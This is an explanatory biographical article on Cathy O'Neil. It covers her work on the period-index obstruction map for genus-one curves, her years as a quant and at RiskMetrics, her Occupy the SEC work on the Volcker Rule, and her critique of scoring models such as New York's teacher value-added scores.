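# Cathy O'Neil: from number theory to algorithmic auditing

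## What mathematics did Cathy O'Neil do, and why did she leave it?

Catherine "Cathy" O'Neil (born 1972) is an American mathematician, data scientist and author. She trained as a number theorist, taught at Barnard College in New York, and moved to the hedge fund D.E. Shaw in 2007. She is best known for her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, about the harm that scoring systems can do, and she also founded ORCAA, a firm that audits such systems. In *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, a July 2026 episode of the SuperDataScience podcast, O'Neil confirmed the host's summary of her career but corrected the order, saying she went from the hedge fund to a risk firm, and then to Occupy Wall Street and data science.

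| Years | Post or work |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Shares the Alice T. Schafer Prize as a junior at the University of California, Berkeley |
| 1999 | PhD in mathematics, Harvard University |
| 1999–2007 | Five years as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, then assistant professor at Barnard College |
| 2007–2009 | Quantitative analyst at D.E. Shaw |
| 2009–2011 | Researcher at RiskMetrics, a risk software company |
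| 2011 | Starts the blog Mathbabe, joins Occupy Wall Street, turns to data science at New York start-ups |
| 2013 | *Doing Data Science*, with Rachel Schutt |
| 2016 | *Weapons of Math Destruction*; founds ORCAA |
| 2022 | *The Shame Machine* |
| 2026 | Starts the podcast *AI Skeptics* |

O'Neil's later work involves algorithms, predictive models and algorithmic audits. She uses "algorithm" to mean a fixed procedure that turns information into a decision or a score. It need not be software. For example, she told SuperDataScience that some of the tools judges consult before sentencing are questionnaires whose points someone adds up. A predictive model is a formula fitted to past data and used to estimate something unknown, such as next week's oil price or the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. After leaving finance, O'Neil built models of people's purchases and clicks, according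 to World Science Festival's *Cathy O'Neil*. An algorithmic audit examines how a decision system can fail, whom the failure would harm and how to measure the harm.

### From Berkeley to Barnard

O'Neil earned the highest freshman score in a statewide high school mathematics competition and began taking courses at MIT in her junior year of high school, according to the prize citation in *Alice T Schafer Mathematics Prize of the AWM*, a page of MacTutor, the history of mathematics archive at St Andrews. At Berkeley she took both undergraduate and graduate courses. The number theorist Kenneth Ribet, who nominated her for the prize, called her "one of the most promising undergraduate students".

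O'Neil shared the 1993 Alice T. Schafer Prize, which goes to undergraduate women, with Dana Pascovici of Dartmouth College, according to the Association for Women in Mathematics' *Alice T. Schafer Prize for Excellence in Mathematics by an Undergraduate Women*. The prize is named after the association's second president, according to Gallian's *The First Twenty-Five Winners of the AWM Alice T. Schafer Prize*. O'Neil then went to Harvard, where she finished her thesis, "Jacobians of Curves of Genus One", under Barry Mazur in 1999. She went on to posts at MIT and Barnard, and the work that other mathematicians still use comes from those years.

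### Curves without rational points

Number theorists ask which equations have solutions in rational numbers (fractions). Genus-one curves are the first family for which no method is known to work every time. The standard example is a plane cubic, a curve defined by a degree-three equation, with no corners or self-crossings. Its points over the complex numbers form the surface of a doughnut, and the genus is the number of holes. If a genus-one curve has at least one point with coordinates in the base number system K, mathematicians call it an elliptic curve, and its points have an addition rule.

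Many genus-one curves have no such point. Selmer's cubic, 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0, has no rational solution apart from x = y = z = 0. Every genus-one curve has an associated elliptic curve, its Jacobian, and the two become isomorphic over a large enough extension of K. The Jacobian of Selmer's cubic is x³ + y³ + 60z³ = 0, which has the obvious point (1, −1, 0).

The index measures how far a curve is from having a point over K. On Selmer's cubic, setting z = 0 and y = 1 gives x³ = −4/3, which has three solutions, none of them rational. Together, though, the three points are defined by an equation with rational coefficients, z = 0. A collection of points defined this way, possibly with multiplicities, is called a rational divisor, and its degree is the number of points counted with multiplicity. The index is the smallest positive degree of a rational divisor on the curve. Selmer's cubic has a rational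 divisor of degree 3, and a divisor of degree 1 would force the curve to have a rational point, which it doesn't have, so its index is 3. Stein (2002), in *There are genus one curves over Q of every odd index*, offers the index as one possible measure of how complicated a curve is.

The period is a weaker measurement than the index. It is the smallest positive degree of a divisor class that the Galois symmetries of K leave unchanged. Two divisors belong to the same class if some function on the curve has its zeros at one and its poles at the other. The symmetries permute the numbers outside K and fix those in K, and they can leave a class unchanged even if they move every divisor in it. Sharif (2008), in *Period and Index of Genus One Curves over Number Fields*, illustrates the difference with a simpler curve, the conic x² + y² = −1 over the real numbers. It has no real points and its index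 is 2, but all its complex points lie in one class, so its period is 1.

A rational divisor always gives a surviving class, so the period P divides the index I. For genus-one curves the index also divides P², so the two numbers have the same prime factors. Selmer's cubic therefore has period 3 as well, but a different curve of period 3 could have index 9. J. W. S. Cassels had shown in 1963 that the two numbers can differ over number fields (the rationals and their finite extensions), but there was no general tool for telling whether they differed for a given curve.

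### The obstruction map

O'Neil supplied one in *The period-index obstruction for elliptic curves* (2002), an eleven-page paper in the *Journal of Number Theory*. Fix an elliptic curve E and a whole number n, and write E[n] for the points of E that give zero when added to themselves n times. The paper studies a map

Ob: H¹(K, E[n]) → Br(K).

The left side is a Galois cohomology group. Each of its elements can be described as a pair consisting of a genus-one curve C with Jacobian E and a surviving divisor class D of degree n on C. The right side is the Brauer group of K, whose elements represent Severi-Brauer varieties. These spaces become ordinary projective space over a larger number system but may not be projective space over K itself. Sharif's conic without real points is an example. Ordinary projective space corresponds to the zero element.

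A class of degree n on a genus-one curve provides n independent functions, which serve as coordinates mapping the curve into a projective space of dimension n − 1. If the class contains a rational divisor, the coordinates can have coefficients in K. If the symmetries fix the class but it contains no rational divisor, the coordinates exist only over a larger field, and the symmetries mix them. The curve still maps into a Severi-Brauer variety over K, and the Brauer class of that variety is the value of the obstruction map.

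If the value is zero, then C maps into ordinary projective space, where a hyperplane whose equation has coefficients in K meets it in n points, counted with multiplicity. These points form a rational divisor of degree n, so the index divides n. Selmer's cubic is an example with n = 3. It lies in the ordinary plane, the value for the class of a line cut is zero, and the line z = 0 gives the divisor of degree 3 found above.

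The curve C does not determine D, because it may have several such classes of degree n, each giving a different pair, or lift, of C. If any lift has value zero, C has a rational divisor of degree n. For a curve of period exactly n, the index equals n if and only if some lift has value zero. When no lift does, the map still gives a bound. If the value of a lift has order l, meaning that l copies of it add up to zero, then the class lD has value zero and contains a rational divisor of degree nl, so the index divides nl.

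### An error and its repair

O'Neil gave a formula for computing the map when every point of E[n] has coordinates in K. The input then reduces to two nonzero numbers a and b, each defined only up to multiplication by nth powers. In her 2002 paper, she identified the output with the norm-residue symbol ⟨a, b⟩, a standard element of the Brauer group that number theorists know how to calculate.

The formula was "not quite correct", as Clark, in *The Period-Index Problem in WC-Groups I*, put it. An anonymous referee of Pete Clark's paper had found the counterexample. Take n = 2 and the curve y² = (x − e₁)(x − e₂)(x − e₃). The map has to vanish on any input that comes from a rational point of E, and one such input is the pair (e₃ − e₁, e₃ − e₂). By varying the three numbers one can reach every pair (a, b) up to squares. If O'Neil's formula held, every symbol would be zero, and over the rationals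 that is false. Clark proved a replacement with two constants that depend on the curve:

Ob(a, b) = ⟨C₁a, C₂b⟩ − ⟨C₁, C₂⟩.

O'Neil published a one-page correction, *Erratum to "The period-index obstruction for elliptic curves"* (2004), in the same journal, and Clark credits conversations with her for many of the ideas in the repair paper. The error did limited damage, since the link between the map and the index never depended on the formula. Sharif still cites the original version for odd n.

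### What others proved with it

Clark mainly used the map to produce curves with the largest possible gap between period and index. If p is a prime and E is an elliptic curve over a number field K that contains the coordinates of all of E[p], then infinitely many genus-one curves with Jacobian E have period p and index p². Over a number field, each curve has only finitely many lifts to check. Clark chooses a and b so that the symbol stays nonzero after each of the corresponding modifications, which is possible because the Brauer group of a number field is large.

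The consequence concerns curves that, like Selmer's cubic, have points over the real numbers and every p-adic number system but none over K. They belong to the Shafarevich-Tate group of E, whose size is among the hardest things to control in the subject. Clark starts with a curve of index p² and enlarges K by an extension of degree p. Because period and index agree in each real or p-adic system, this extension can be chosen to give the curve points everywhere locally. The curve still has no point over the extended field itself, which would take degree at least p², so it is now an element of the Shafarevich-Tate group over that field. Clark repeats the argument with independent curves to make the p-part of the group as large as desired over extensions of degree p.

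In *Period, index and potential sha* (2008), Clark and Sharif then settled which pairs occur. For every P and I with P dividing I and I dividing P², there is a genus-one curve over some number field with period P and index I. They also dropped the condition on torsion points, showing that for each P above 1, every elliptic curve over a number field is the Jacobian of infinitely many curves of period P and index P². Clark extended the obstruction to higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves in *The Period-Index Problem in WC-Groups II*.

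The map also matters in the search for actual solutions. Descent is a way to look for rational points on an elliptic curve by searching a finite list of covering curves, on which the same points have smaller coordinates. The search requires equations for these covering curves. For n = 2, *Visible 2-torsion in the Tate-Shafarevich group of an elliptic curve* (2026) notes that a covering curve has an equation of the form y² = quartic exactly when its obstruction is zero. O'Neil wrote "Explicit n-descent on elliptic curves" with four co-authors. Its first part appeared in 2008, when she was already at the hedge fund.

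In *Elliptic Curves and Their Principal Homogeneous Spaces*, Mackall and Rekuski (2024) reverse the question by starting with a Severi-Brauer variety and asking which genus-one curves fit inside it. For a given elliptic curve E, this amounts to asking which Brauer classes are values of what they call the Clark-O'Neil obstruction map. In one proof, they follow O'Neil's "original (but incorrect)" approach to the formula and work out the missing error term for even n.

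In her 2002 paper, O'Neil showed that a value of order l forces the index to divide nl, and asked whether the best lift always gives the exact index. The question stayed open for 24 years. Sharif hoped in 2008 that the best lift always did, and had to arrange his examples so that it held. *Counterexamples to O'Neil's Period-Index Problem on Elliptic Curves* (Shang and Niu, 2026) shows that it does not always do so, by constructing infinitely many curves of period 8 and index 16 for which every lift has a value of order 8. For these curves, O'Neil's bound gives 8 × 8 = 64, no better than the general rule that the index divides the square of the period. The map still gives the correct index at n = 16, where a class that is not twice a degree-8 class has value zero. Shang and Niu found the counterexample with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

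This is a good record for an eleven-page paper that contains a mistake. Specialists in genus-one curves and Brauer groups use the map, but it has no connection to the statistics O'Neil took up afterwards.

### Leaving Barnard

O'Neil explained why she quit in a January 2012 interview for Frontline's *The Financial Crisis*, a series by the American public broadcaster PBS. As a child, she was drawn to mathematics because an answer was either right or wrong. She had wanted to be a professor since she was 13 or 14, but when she became one, she found that parts of the job did not suit her. Feedback was slow and mixed. She had expected mathematicians to value one another for their theorems, but came to think this was naive because so much depended on whether people liked you and thought your field was important.

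The history of the obstruction map fits at least the complaint about speed, although O'Neil did not mention that history. The printed correction took about two years to appear, and the answer to her question came long after she had left the field.

O'Neil gave the interview about five years after the decision, when she had turned against finance too, so her account may be tidier than the one she would have given in 2007. It also leaves out pay. An August 2016 article, which survives as an excerpt in Trusted Insight's *Hedge Funds*, describes the Barnard post as tenure-track and says that D.E. Shaw offered three times the salary. O'Neil told Frontline that she never much cared about money and had no wish to be rich. Both can be true, and she did acknowledge that money attracted her in another way. She wanted to be part of the world outside the university and to be "measured by something I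 understood". At a hedge fund the bottom line was money, and she expected to use that figure to judge how well she was doing.

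## What did O'Neil see in finance and at Occupy Wall Street?

O'Neil worked as a quant at D.E. Shaw from June 2007 to May 2009, during the financial crisis. Quants use statistics to predict markets or measure financial risk. Her group of about twenty people traded futures, contracts that fix a price today for something that changes hands later. She told Frontline that she tried to predict the prices of futures on crude oil, bonds and stock indices, usually a day or a week ahead.

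O'Neil described the routine in an article for the American Mathematical Society, which a blogger reposted as *A View on the Transition from Academia To Finance* (2012). She spent most of her time writing code to test models. For about one week in thirteen, she was on call for the program that decided what to trade and when. The article is favourable, and in it she hoped to "improve the world in some small way" through the job. D.E. Shaw's lawyers took out "a bunch of stuff", according to mathbabe's *Working with Larry Summers (part 1)* (2011), a post on the blog O'Neil later started. But she didn't blame them for the article's favourable tone. In a comment under mathbabe's *Working with Larry Summers (part 3)* (2011), she said she had been more positive near the beginning, when she was still learning the craft and did not judge it.

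Finding predictable patterns in market prices gets harder as more people do it. Suppose the price of oil tends to rise on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy on Thursday, which pushes Thursday's price up, and sell on Friday, which pushes Friday's price down. The gap narrows until it no longer covers the cost of trading. O'Neil told Frontline that finding such patterns was really easy in the 1980s and pretty easy in the 1990s, and that every model lost signal over time.

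Crowding is also dangerous. In August 2007, in what D.E. Shaw's staff called "the kerfuffle", many funds with similar holdings sold at once, and the firm's equities group lost money as it liquidated its own holdings.

### Trading ahead of pension funds

Some patterns exist because a large buyer has to follow rules. A pension or mutual fund may have to hold certain assets at the end of each quarter, and O'Neil said that many managers put off the necessary trades until the last few days. Her colleagues called this "dumb money". A hedge fund that expects the purchases can buy first.

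Suppose a pension fund has to buy a million shares, the price is $100, and every 100,000 shares of net buying pushes the price up by 4 cents.

1. Without interference, the pension fund pushes the price from $100 to $100.40 and pays $100.20 a share on average.
2. A hedge fund anticipates this and buys 500,000 shares first. The price rises to $100.20, and the hedge fund pays $100.10 on average.
3. The pension fund then buys its million shares, half of them from the hedge fund. The price goes from $100.20 to $100.40, so the pension fund pays $100.30 on average.
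4. The hedge fund has made 20 cents on each of 500,000 shares, which is $100,000. The pension fund has paid an extra 10 cents on each of a million shares, which is also $100,000.

The savers lose exactly what the hedge fund gains. The amount is only a tenth of a percent of the purchase, but traders can repeat the trade every quarter. The buying hasn't changed what the shares are worth, so the price may well fall back afterwards.

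It is unclear whether D.E. Shaw took advantage of pension funds. In the earliest account, mathbabe's *Working with Larry Summers (part 2)* (2011), O'Neil described her last project as "a way of collecting dumb money from pension funds" but said she didn't know whether the model was ever used. She was firmer in a 2013 interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, saying "we were taking advantage" of people's pension savings, according to readers' translations under mathbabe's *Who speaks Hebrew* (2013). The 2011 version deserves more trust because it is earlier and separates what she worked on from what the firm did. No one else has confirmed either version, and O'Neil had signed agreements not to discuss her work.

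She never accused the firm of breaking the law, and told Frontline, "As far as I know, nothing illegal ever happened." She did use the word "front-run", which in law usually refers to a broker trading ahead of a customer's order. But the hedge fund she described had no customer order to trade ahead of and only predicted what other funds would do.

One commenter on the 2011 post defended the trade as a charge for liquidity (the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much). In this view, a fund manager who doesn't bother to spread out purchases is to blame, like a shopper who pays department-store prices for something cheaper online. The argument works best if few people want to sell at the end of the quarter, because the hedge fund then supplies shares when the pension fund needs them. In the example above, other sellers would have supplied the same shares without the hedge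 fund. The shopper comparison is also imperfect, because the savers pay for the manager's mistake.

One of the Calcalist translators had worked at D.E. Shaw in the 1990s and had "a different take on that experience" from O'Neil's. O'Neil told Frontline that the firm was about as nice as Wall Street got, and wrote that people who stayed were not necessarily immoral. She left partly because the pension project disgusted her, but she also thought the firm had hired too many quants and felt she was "inside a sinking ship".

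### Risk reports at RiskMetrics

O'Neil then applied to regulators, including the Federal Reserve, and got no reply, according to the Calcalist interview. In 2009 she joined the software company RiskMetrics. It began inside JPMorgan, which gave away its method for measuring risk in the 1990s and set up a small group to teach it, according to a New York Times passage that a reader posted on Slashdot (2009).

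Regulators required big banks to use an outside risk vendor, and RiskMetrics sent them reports every day. O'Neil came to believe that nobody read them. She told Frontline that something in the analysis would break and nobody would notice, though she gave no details. She told Calcalist that when the largest banks called, they asked about colours and fonts and never about the numbers. She thought this was because the government had bailed these banks out, so they had little reason to worry about losses. But she saw the banks only from the vendor's side, where a bank that relied on its own risk figures and bought the reports to satisfy regulators would have looked much the same as one that didn't worry about losses.

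The method JPMorgan gave away was value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. If the one-day 95% VaR is $10 million, the portfolio should lose more than that on about one day in 20. In *Principle II*, the risk manager Aaron Brown adds that the definition assumes markets are normal and the holdings don't change during the day.

VaR does not measure how bad the worst days are, so a trader can hide losses there. Take a position that earns $0.1 million on 96% of days and loses $50 million on the other 4%. The 95% VaR ignores the worst 5% of days, which include all the disasters, and shows no loss. The average result is

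0.96 × $0.1 million − 0.04 × $50 million ≈ −$1.9 million a day.

The usual check on a VaR model is to count how often losses exceed the stated figure. This position passes because it loses money on only 4% of days. People in the industry knew the trick. In *How to spot a VaR cheat*, Humphreys explained how traders could exploit VaR's weaknesses to appear to take no risk at all.

Banks can also make the figure look better by choosing which data to use and how to weight it. Some models give each past day 0.97 times the weight of the day after it. A crash then loses half its weight in about 23 trading days and 95% of it in about 100, so a few calm months make a portfolio look safe again.

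In mathbabe's *We're not just predicting the future, we're causing the future* (2012), O'Neil proposed requiring a range of VaR percentages and decay factors. In the example, a 97% VaR would show the full $50 million loss. This makes cheating harder but does not prevent it, because a trader could then choose a position that fails on only 0.5% of days, which even a 99% VaR would miss. O'Neil later used several measures in her audits as well.

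JP Onstwedder, who worked on risk at a bank, replied under the post that his bank already tested the entire range of confidence levels and historical periods, adding, "We're not complete idiots, you know." O'Neil told him to stop assuming that returns follow the normal distribution, a bell curve under which extreme losses are very rare. He answered that the bank adjusted for this, though he suspected its method wasn't "terribly clever". The exchange shows that at least one bank took the numbers more seriously than the clients O'Neil described.

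VaR had prominent critics and defenders well before O'Neil wrote about it. The former trader Nassim Taleb called it worse than useless because it leaves out the worst 1% of days. Most of the risk experts The New York Times interviewed disagreed because they thought it valuable to manage risk 99% of the time (quoted in *The Strange Death of Risk Management*, Elfenbein, 2009). In *Red-Blooded Risk*, Brown (2011) defended VaR because people can check it against what happens. That is a good reason for a trading desk to use it every day, but a regulator assessing whether a bank could fail needs something else, since banks fail on the days VaR leaves out.

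### Leaving finance and starting mathbabe

O'Neil's accounts of what happened next differ. Speaking to SuperDataScience in 2026, she placed Occupy before her move to data science. In the January 2012 Frontline interview, she said she quit RiskMetrics in early 2011, went to an internet start-up and joined Occupy that autumn.

The earlier account is more reliable. O'Neil gave it about four months after the protests began, and it fits her blog post of 15 June 2011, which describes the start-up job before the first protesters camped in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street, that September. The 2012 interview does get the order of two earlier events wrong. O'Neil placed a conversation after the collapse of Lehman Brothers but before the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although the takeover came before the collapse.

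O'Neil started her blog, mathbabe, in 2011, a few months before Occupy. She wanted to share statistical techniques that hedge funds kept to themselves, point out corruption in finance, and explain the models behind financial terms. She thought experts used confusing language to signal authority, and that readers should not trust experts who refused to define their terms.

In two early posts on her blog, mathbabe, O'Neil explained how common economic and financial figures are calculated. *What is seasonal adjustment* (2011) uses the example of home sales. If January sales usually run 20% below the monthly average, then 80,000 sales in January correspond to an annual pace of 100,000 a month. *What is an earnings surprise* (2011) defines the surprise as a company's actual earnings minus a forecast, and shows that there is more than one way to make the forecast. If a company earns 74 cents a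 share, the news is good compared with an analysts' forecast of 70 cents, but slightly bad compared with a forecast of 75 cents from a model based on past quarters. A newspaper that reports a surprise without naming the forecast therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

### The Alternative Banking group

A friend who worked in finance and wrote for O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, as FogOfWar told her about the protest. Soon afterwards, she heard an occupier tell a reporter that they would ban short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. O'Neil had just defended the practice on her blog, arguing that bets against a company give the market information about it. She cited the MIT economist Andrew Lo, who likened a ban to a doctor turning off a heart monitor.

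The occupier's idea was less ignorant than she first thought. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, had banned short selling of financial stocks for a few weeks in 2008. A bank depends on the confidence of its lenders, so a falling share price can help cause the failure that short sellers are betting on. The heart monitor comparison leaves out this effect, because a monitor does not affect the patient.

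O'Neil decided to argue with the protesters from the inside. She went to the first meeting of Occupy's Alternative Banking group, held in the office of its founder, Carne Ross, who ran the diplomatic advisory group Independent Diplomat. About 30 or 40 people came, and about 60 the following week, including people from banks, hedge funds and the SEC. Ross then asked them to split in two. His half planned a new financial system and a bank of its own. The other half worked on reforming the existing system, and O'Neil ran its meetings as facilitator.

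### The Volcker Rule letter

A subgroup called Occupy the SEC worked on the Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010. The rule bars banks from proprietary trading (betting with their own money) but lets them make markets (buying and selling to serve customers). The two are hard to tell apart because a bank that buys a bond from a customer and holds it until another customer wants it is also betting on the bond's price.

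Regulators had proposed to look for banks whose risk numbers swung wildly. In mathbabe's *Occupy the SEC* (2011), O'Neil pointed out that their draft rule asked for a daily 99% value at risk (VaR) without specifying how to calculate it. A bank could assume a standard curve, replay past days or simulate random ones, and it could choose how far back to look. She joined a call with SEC staff in January 2012 and told them that a bank could use this freedom to make its numbers look stable. They asked her to suggest better wording, as she recounted in mathbabe's *How's it going with the Volcker Rule* (2012). One of her ideas was to make every bank run its model on the same benchmark portfolio, so that regulators could see which models gave low readings.

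Her part in the letter was small. She wrote in mathbabe's *Occupy the SEC shows us all how to occupy* (2013) that she had talked to the subgroup "briefly" about risk models. Its members met twice a week for months and went through the 298-page proposal line by line, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*. In February 2012 they submitted a 325-page letter answering 244 of the regulators' 395 questions, according to the group's statement in PortlandWiki's *Occupy the SEC*. Reason Foundation is a free-market think tank, but its *Occupy the SEC* ranked the letter among the best researched of the thousands that regulators received.

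The financial industry objected that the rule would reduce liquidity. Its trade association, SIFMA, paid the consultancy Oliver Wyman for a study. Oliver Wyman warned that corporate bonds would become harder to trade and that investors would then demand higher interest from the companies that issue them. The economist Simon Johnson replied that Oliver Wyman had assumed all the banned trading would disappear, when other firms could take over much of it. Oliver Wyman had also used estimates from the crisis years. Johnson calculated that with figures from 2004 to 2007, the effect would be between a fifth and a twentieth as large. Even though the industry paid for the study, its objection has some force, because some cost would remain and market making is hard to separate from betting. O'Neil was "not a huge fan" of the draft rule either, but because she thought it had too many exceptions and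 was too easy for banks to game.

Five agencies adopted the final rule on 10 December 2013, according to Krawiec and Liu's *The Volcker Rule*. The agencies' explanation of the rule cites the Occupy letter 284 times. O'Neil called this a clear victory and thought the rule would probably have been much worse without the group. The number of citations alone does not prove this, because the law requires regulators to answer the comments they receive, as Occupy the SEC (2012) itself explained. Akshat Tewary, a member of the group, said in an interview quoted by Happening Here (2013) that the regulators agreed in many places and disagreed in many others. The group gave the final rule a C−. It had sued the agencies in February 2013 for taking too long, but the judge found that it had no standing.

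The Alternative Banking group's later projects included a 2013 book, *Occupy Finance*. O'Neil reported on mathbabe that the group also asked the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make credit-score models open source. She told SuperDataScience that she ran the group at Columbia University for ten years, and that its members taught her to think about power and who usually suffers from bias. She began to apply those lessons to her day job in advertising technology.

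## What do O'Neil's books and public statements argue?

O'Neil's first job after finance was at a start-up that sold targeted advertising. She predicted who would buy something on the travel site Expedia, so the start-up could show those people ads. Google's motto was still "don't be evil", and she told SuperDataScience she was relieved to no longer be "doing bad stuff". According to the Shorenstein Center's summary of one of her talks, *Cathy O'Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the work seemed harmless to her until a venture capitalist visited the office. The visitor said they never wanted to see another ad for the University of Phoenix, a for-profit college, because "that's not for people like me".

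O'Neil concluded that ad targeting would divide the internet by class. A model that finds likely hotel guests can just as easily find poor people who might use federal money to enroll in an online degree. The college gets that money, Google gets paid for the ad, and the student may end up with debt and no degree.

O'Neil had seen something similar in finance, where banks mixed bad mortgages into securities with good ratings and people "stop asking questions when they see formulas". When she warned other data scientists, they told her to shush, as people in finance had. The financial crash was at least public, whereas someone who never gets a good offer may not know that a model has scored them.

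### The books before the book

O'Neil had worked out most of the argument by December 2012. In her slides for a talk, *How is math used outside academia*, she asked the same questions of several models, including what each one assumes, how anyone checks it, how easily people can game it and how far it reaches. She began with value at risk, which traders had learned to game, and then turned to teacher scores. She wrote "None!" under "evaluation method" for the teacher scores. She thought such models drew their power from "the authority of the inscrutable".

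The slides also describe a "death spiral" in insurance. If ten people in a hundred will each need $10,000 of medical care and nobody knows which ten, everyone can pay $1,000 to cover the costs. If a model can predict perfectly who the ten are, an insurer can charge them $10,000 each and the other ninety nothing, which gives the ninety no reason to complain. The ten then pay the full cost of their own care, so they no longer have insurance in any useful sense.

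When O'Neil wanted to write a book attacking data science, her agent asked why she should be the one to write it. *Doing Data Science* (2013) was partly her answer, a "calling card" to prove that she was a data scientist who could write. It grew out of a Columbia University course that O'Neil says she invented with her co-author, Rachel Schutt. They invited working data scientists to explain what they did all day, and O'Neil blogged the classes as they happened. Most of the book covers techniques such as decision trees, but it also raises ethical concerns.

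She published another book, *On Being a Data Skeptic*, while working at Johnson Research Labs. She also started the Lede Program in data journalism at Columbia, according to New America, a think tank. The program fits her 2016 complaint that many journalists fear mathematics and that technology reporters often write down whatever a company's publicist tells them.

### Weapons of Math Destruction

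In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil set three tests for a harmful model. The first is opacity, meaning that the people it scores can't see how it works. The second is scale, since a bad rule does less harm in one office than across a country. The third is damage to people's lives. A simple model can meet all three. In 2026 she gave a slightly different list: secrecy, nobody responsible for mistakes, and no way to opt out.

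The book made the longlist for the 2016 National Book Award for Nonfiction and won the Mathematical Association of America's Euler Book Prize in 2019. O'Neil's publisher, Penguin Random House, calls it a bestseller.

Much of O'Neil's argument depends on feedback. A baseball team that overrates a player learns of its mistake when it loses games. But suppose a lender turns down a student because people from the same postcode often default. Without the loan, the student misses college, earns less and becomes a worse credit risk. The lender's model then looks right, partly because the refusal made the student more likely to default. The lender also never learns whether the student would have repaid, so it can't tell if the refusal was a mistake.

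O'Neil worries most about recidivism scores, which estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again and which some judges have used in deciding sentences. She conceded in 2016 that many are "actually pretty accurate", but said this was because policing is racist. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, a model can predict arrests correctly and still be wrong about who is dangerous, so predicting arrests more accurately would not fix the problem.

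### The New York teacher scores

A value-added model predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores and other characteristics. The teacher's value added is the average difference between the pupils' actual and predicted scores. If a class is predicted to average 670 and averages 674, the teacher's value added is 4 points. New York calculated value added separately by subject and grade, according to the *Statement on NYC Teacher Value Added Model* (2011), and compared each teacher with others in the same grade. The reports covered only about 12,000 of the city's nearly 80,000 teachers, according to City Limits.

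Kiri Soares, a Brooklyn principal, told O'Neil about the scores in 2011. Soares had asked her contact at the education department for the formula, and the contact replied that it was math and she wouldn't understand it, as O'Neil recalled in a TED talk that appears in Angry Bear's *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil*. The New York Post obtained the teachers' names and scores through a freedom of information request and published them. O'Neil filed the same kind of request for the formula and source code, but it was denied.

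Publishing the scores did let outsiders check how consistent they were. *Gary Rubinstein's Analysis of NYC Value-Added Data, Part 1 and 2* (Rubinstein, 2012) compared scores for the same teacher in three ways. The last row of the table shows the result expected from two random rankings.

| Comparison | Teachers | Average gap, out of 100 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2010 | about 13,000 | 25 points | 0.35 |
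| Maths and English, same pupils, 2010 | 5,675 | 22 points | "almost no correlation" |
| Two grades, same subject, 2010 | 665 | nearly 30 points | 0.24 |
| Random rankings | – | 33 points | 0 |

One teacher scored 97 for sixth-grade maths and 6 for seventh-grade maths in the same year. More than a quarter of the 665 teachers had gaps of at least 40 points.

Some of Rubinstein's other arguments are weaker. He thought it damning that about half the teachers fell in the rankings from one year to the next, but in a ranking one teacher can only rise if another falls. And if the underlying scores follow a bell curve, an average gap of 22 points between maths and English implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, which is much stronger than "almost no correlation".

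A score can contain real information and still fluctuate. Suppose, for example, that pupils' results vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 20 points, for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

1. In a class of 25, the average scatters by 20/√25 = 4 points.
2. Suppose real differences between teachers have a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between one year's score and the next is then 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36, close to Rubinstein's 0.35.
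3. Averaging three years cuts the scatter to 4/√3 ≈ 2.3 points. The three-year average has a correlation of about 0.48 with the following year's score.

The last figure is also close to the real one. In NEPC's *Beware Of Anecdotes in the Value-Added Debate*, Matthew Di Carlo of the Albert Shanker Institute put the correlation at around 0.50 for estimates that used two to four earlier years.

Di Carlo was responding to the case of Tim Clifford, a teacher with 20 years' experience whose score went from 6 to 96 in one year. In *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief*, Clifford (2012) said he had taught the same grade in the same school both years, with the same curriculum and many of the same lessons. Di Carlo pointed out that for every teacher whose score moved more than 90 points, there were almost 100 whose scores moved less than 10. That is a fair warning about relying on anecdotes,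 but it wouldn't help a teacher whose job depended on the score of 6.

O'Neil's own descriptions of the model vary. In 2026 she called it "a random number generator pretty much", which the numbers don't support. In *Why Chetty's Value-Added Model studies leave me unconvinced* (2014), she said she had never called the scores totally meaningless, only too imprecise for holding individual teachers accountable, which is a much better claim. In the comments she put the model's correlation "with itself" at 24%, which matches Rubinstein's lowest figure, from his smallest group, but in her 2012 slides she put it at 14%.

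### What the economists found

The 2014 post was a reply to three economists who had asked whether high-scoring teachers do their pupils any lasting good. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) linked the school records of about a million children to tax records. They compared pupils with similar earlier scores but different teachers. They also looked at what happened to the next year's pupils when a high-scoring teacher left a school.

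Having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raised a student's chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and raised earnings at 28 by 1.3%. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would add an estimated $250,000 to the lifetime income of a class, in present value. The estimate falls to $185,000 if the bottom 5% are identified from only three years of scores, because some of the teachers replaced are better than their scores indicate.

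O'Neil objected that the data began in 1989, before districts threatened teachers' jobs over test scores. Once districts do so, teachers have a reason to teach to the test or cheat, and a high score may no longer mean the same thing. The economists had already expressed a similar reservation, writing that value added could be useful for evaluation if it remained as good a signal once districts used it for that purpose. In an online summary, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, they called value added "one useful input".

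She also doubted that they had dealt with the danger to individual teachers, though they had done so in a footnote. They estimated that 3.2% of elementary maths teachers whose three-year scores put them in the bottom 5% were really better than the median. That's reassuring about the worst mistakes, but the estimate leaves out teachers who are a bit below average and lose their jobs as if they were among the worst. It also assumes the scores aren't biased.

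Rothstein (2016), in *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced the main results with data from North Carolina but found that when a school's teachers changed, its pupils tended to change too. Classes that got higher-scoring teachers had already done better the year before, when they had other teachers. After adjusting for this, Rothstein found moderate bias and concluded that the long-run results "cannot support strong conclusions". He estimated that even in a best case, bias would misclassify about a quarter of teachers.

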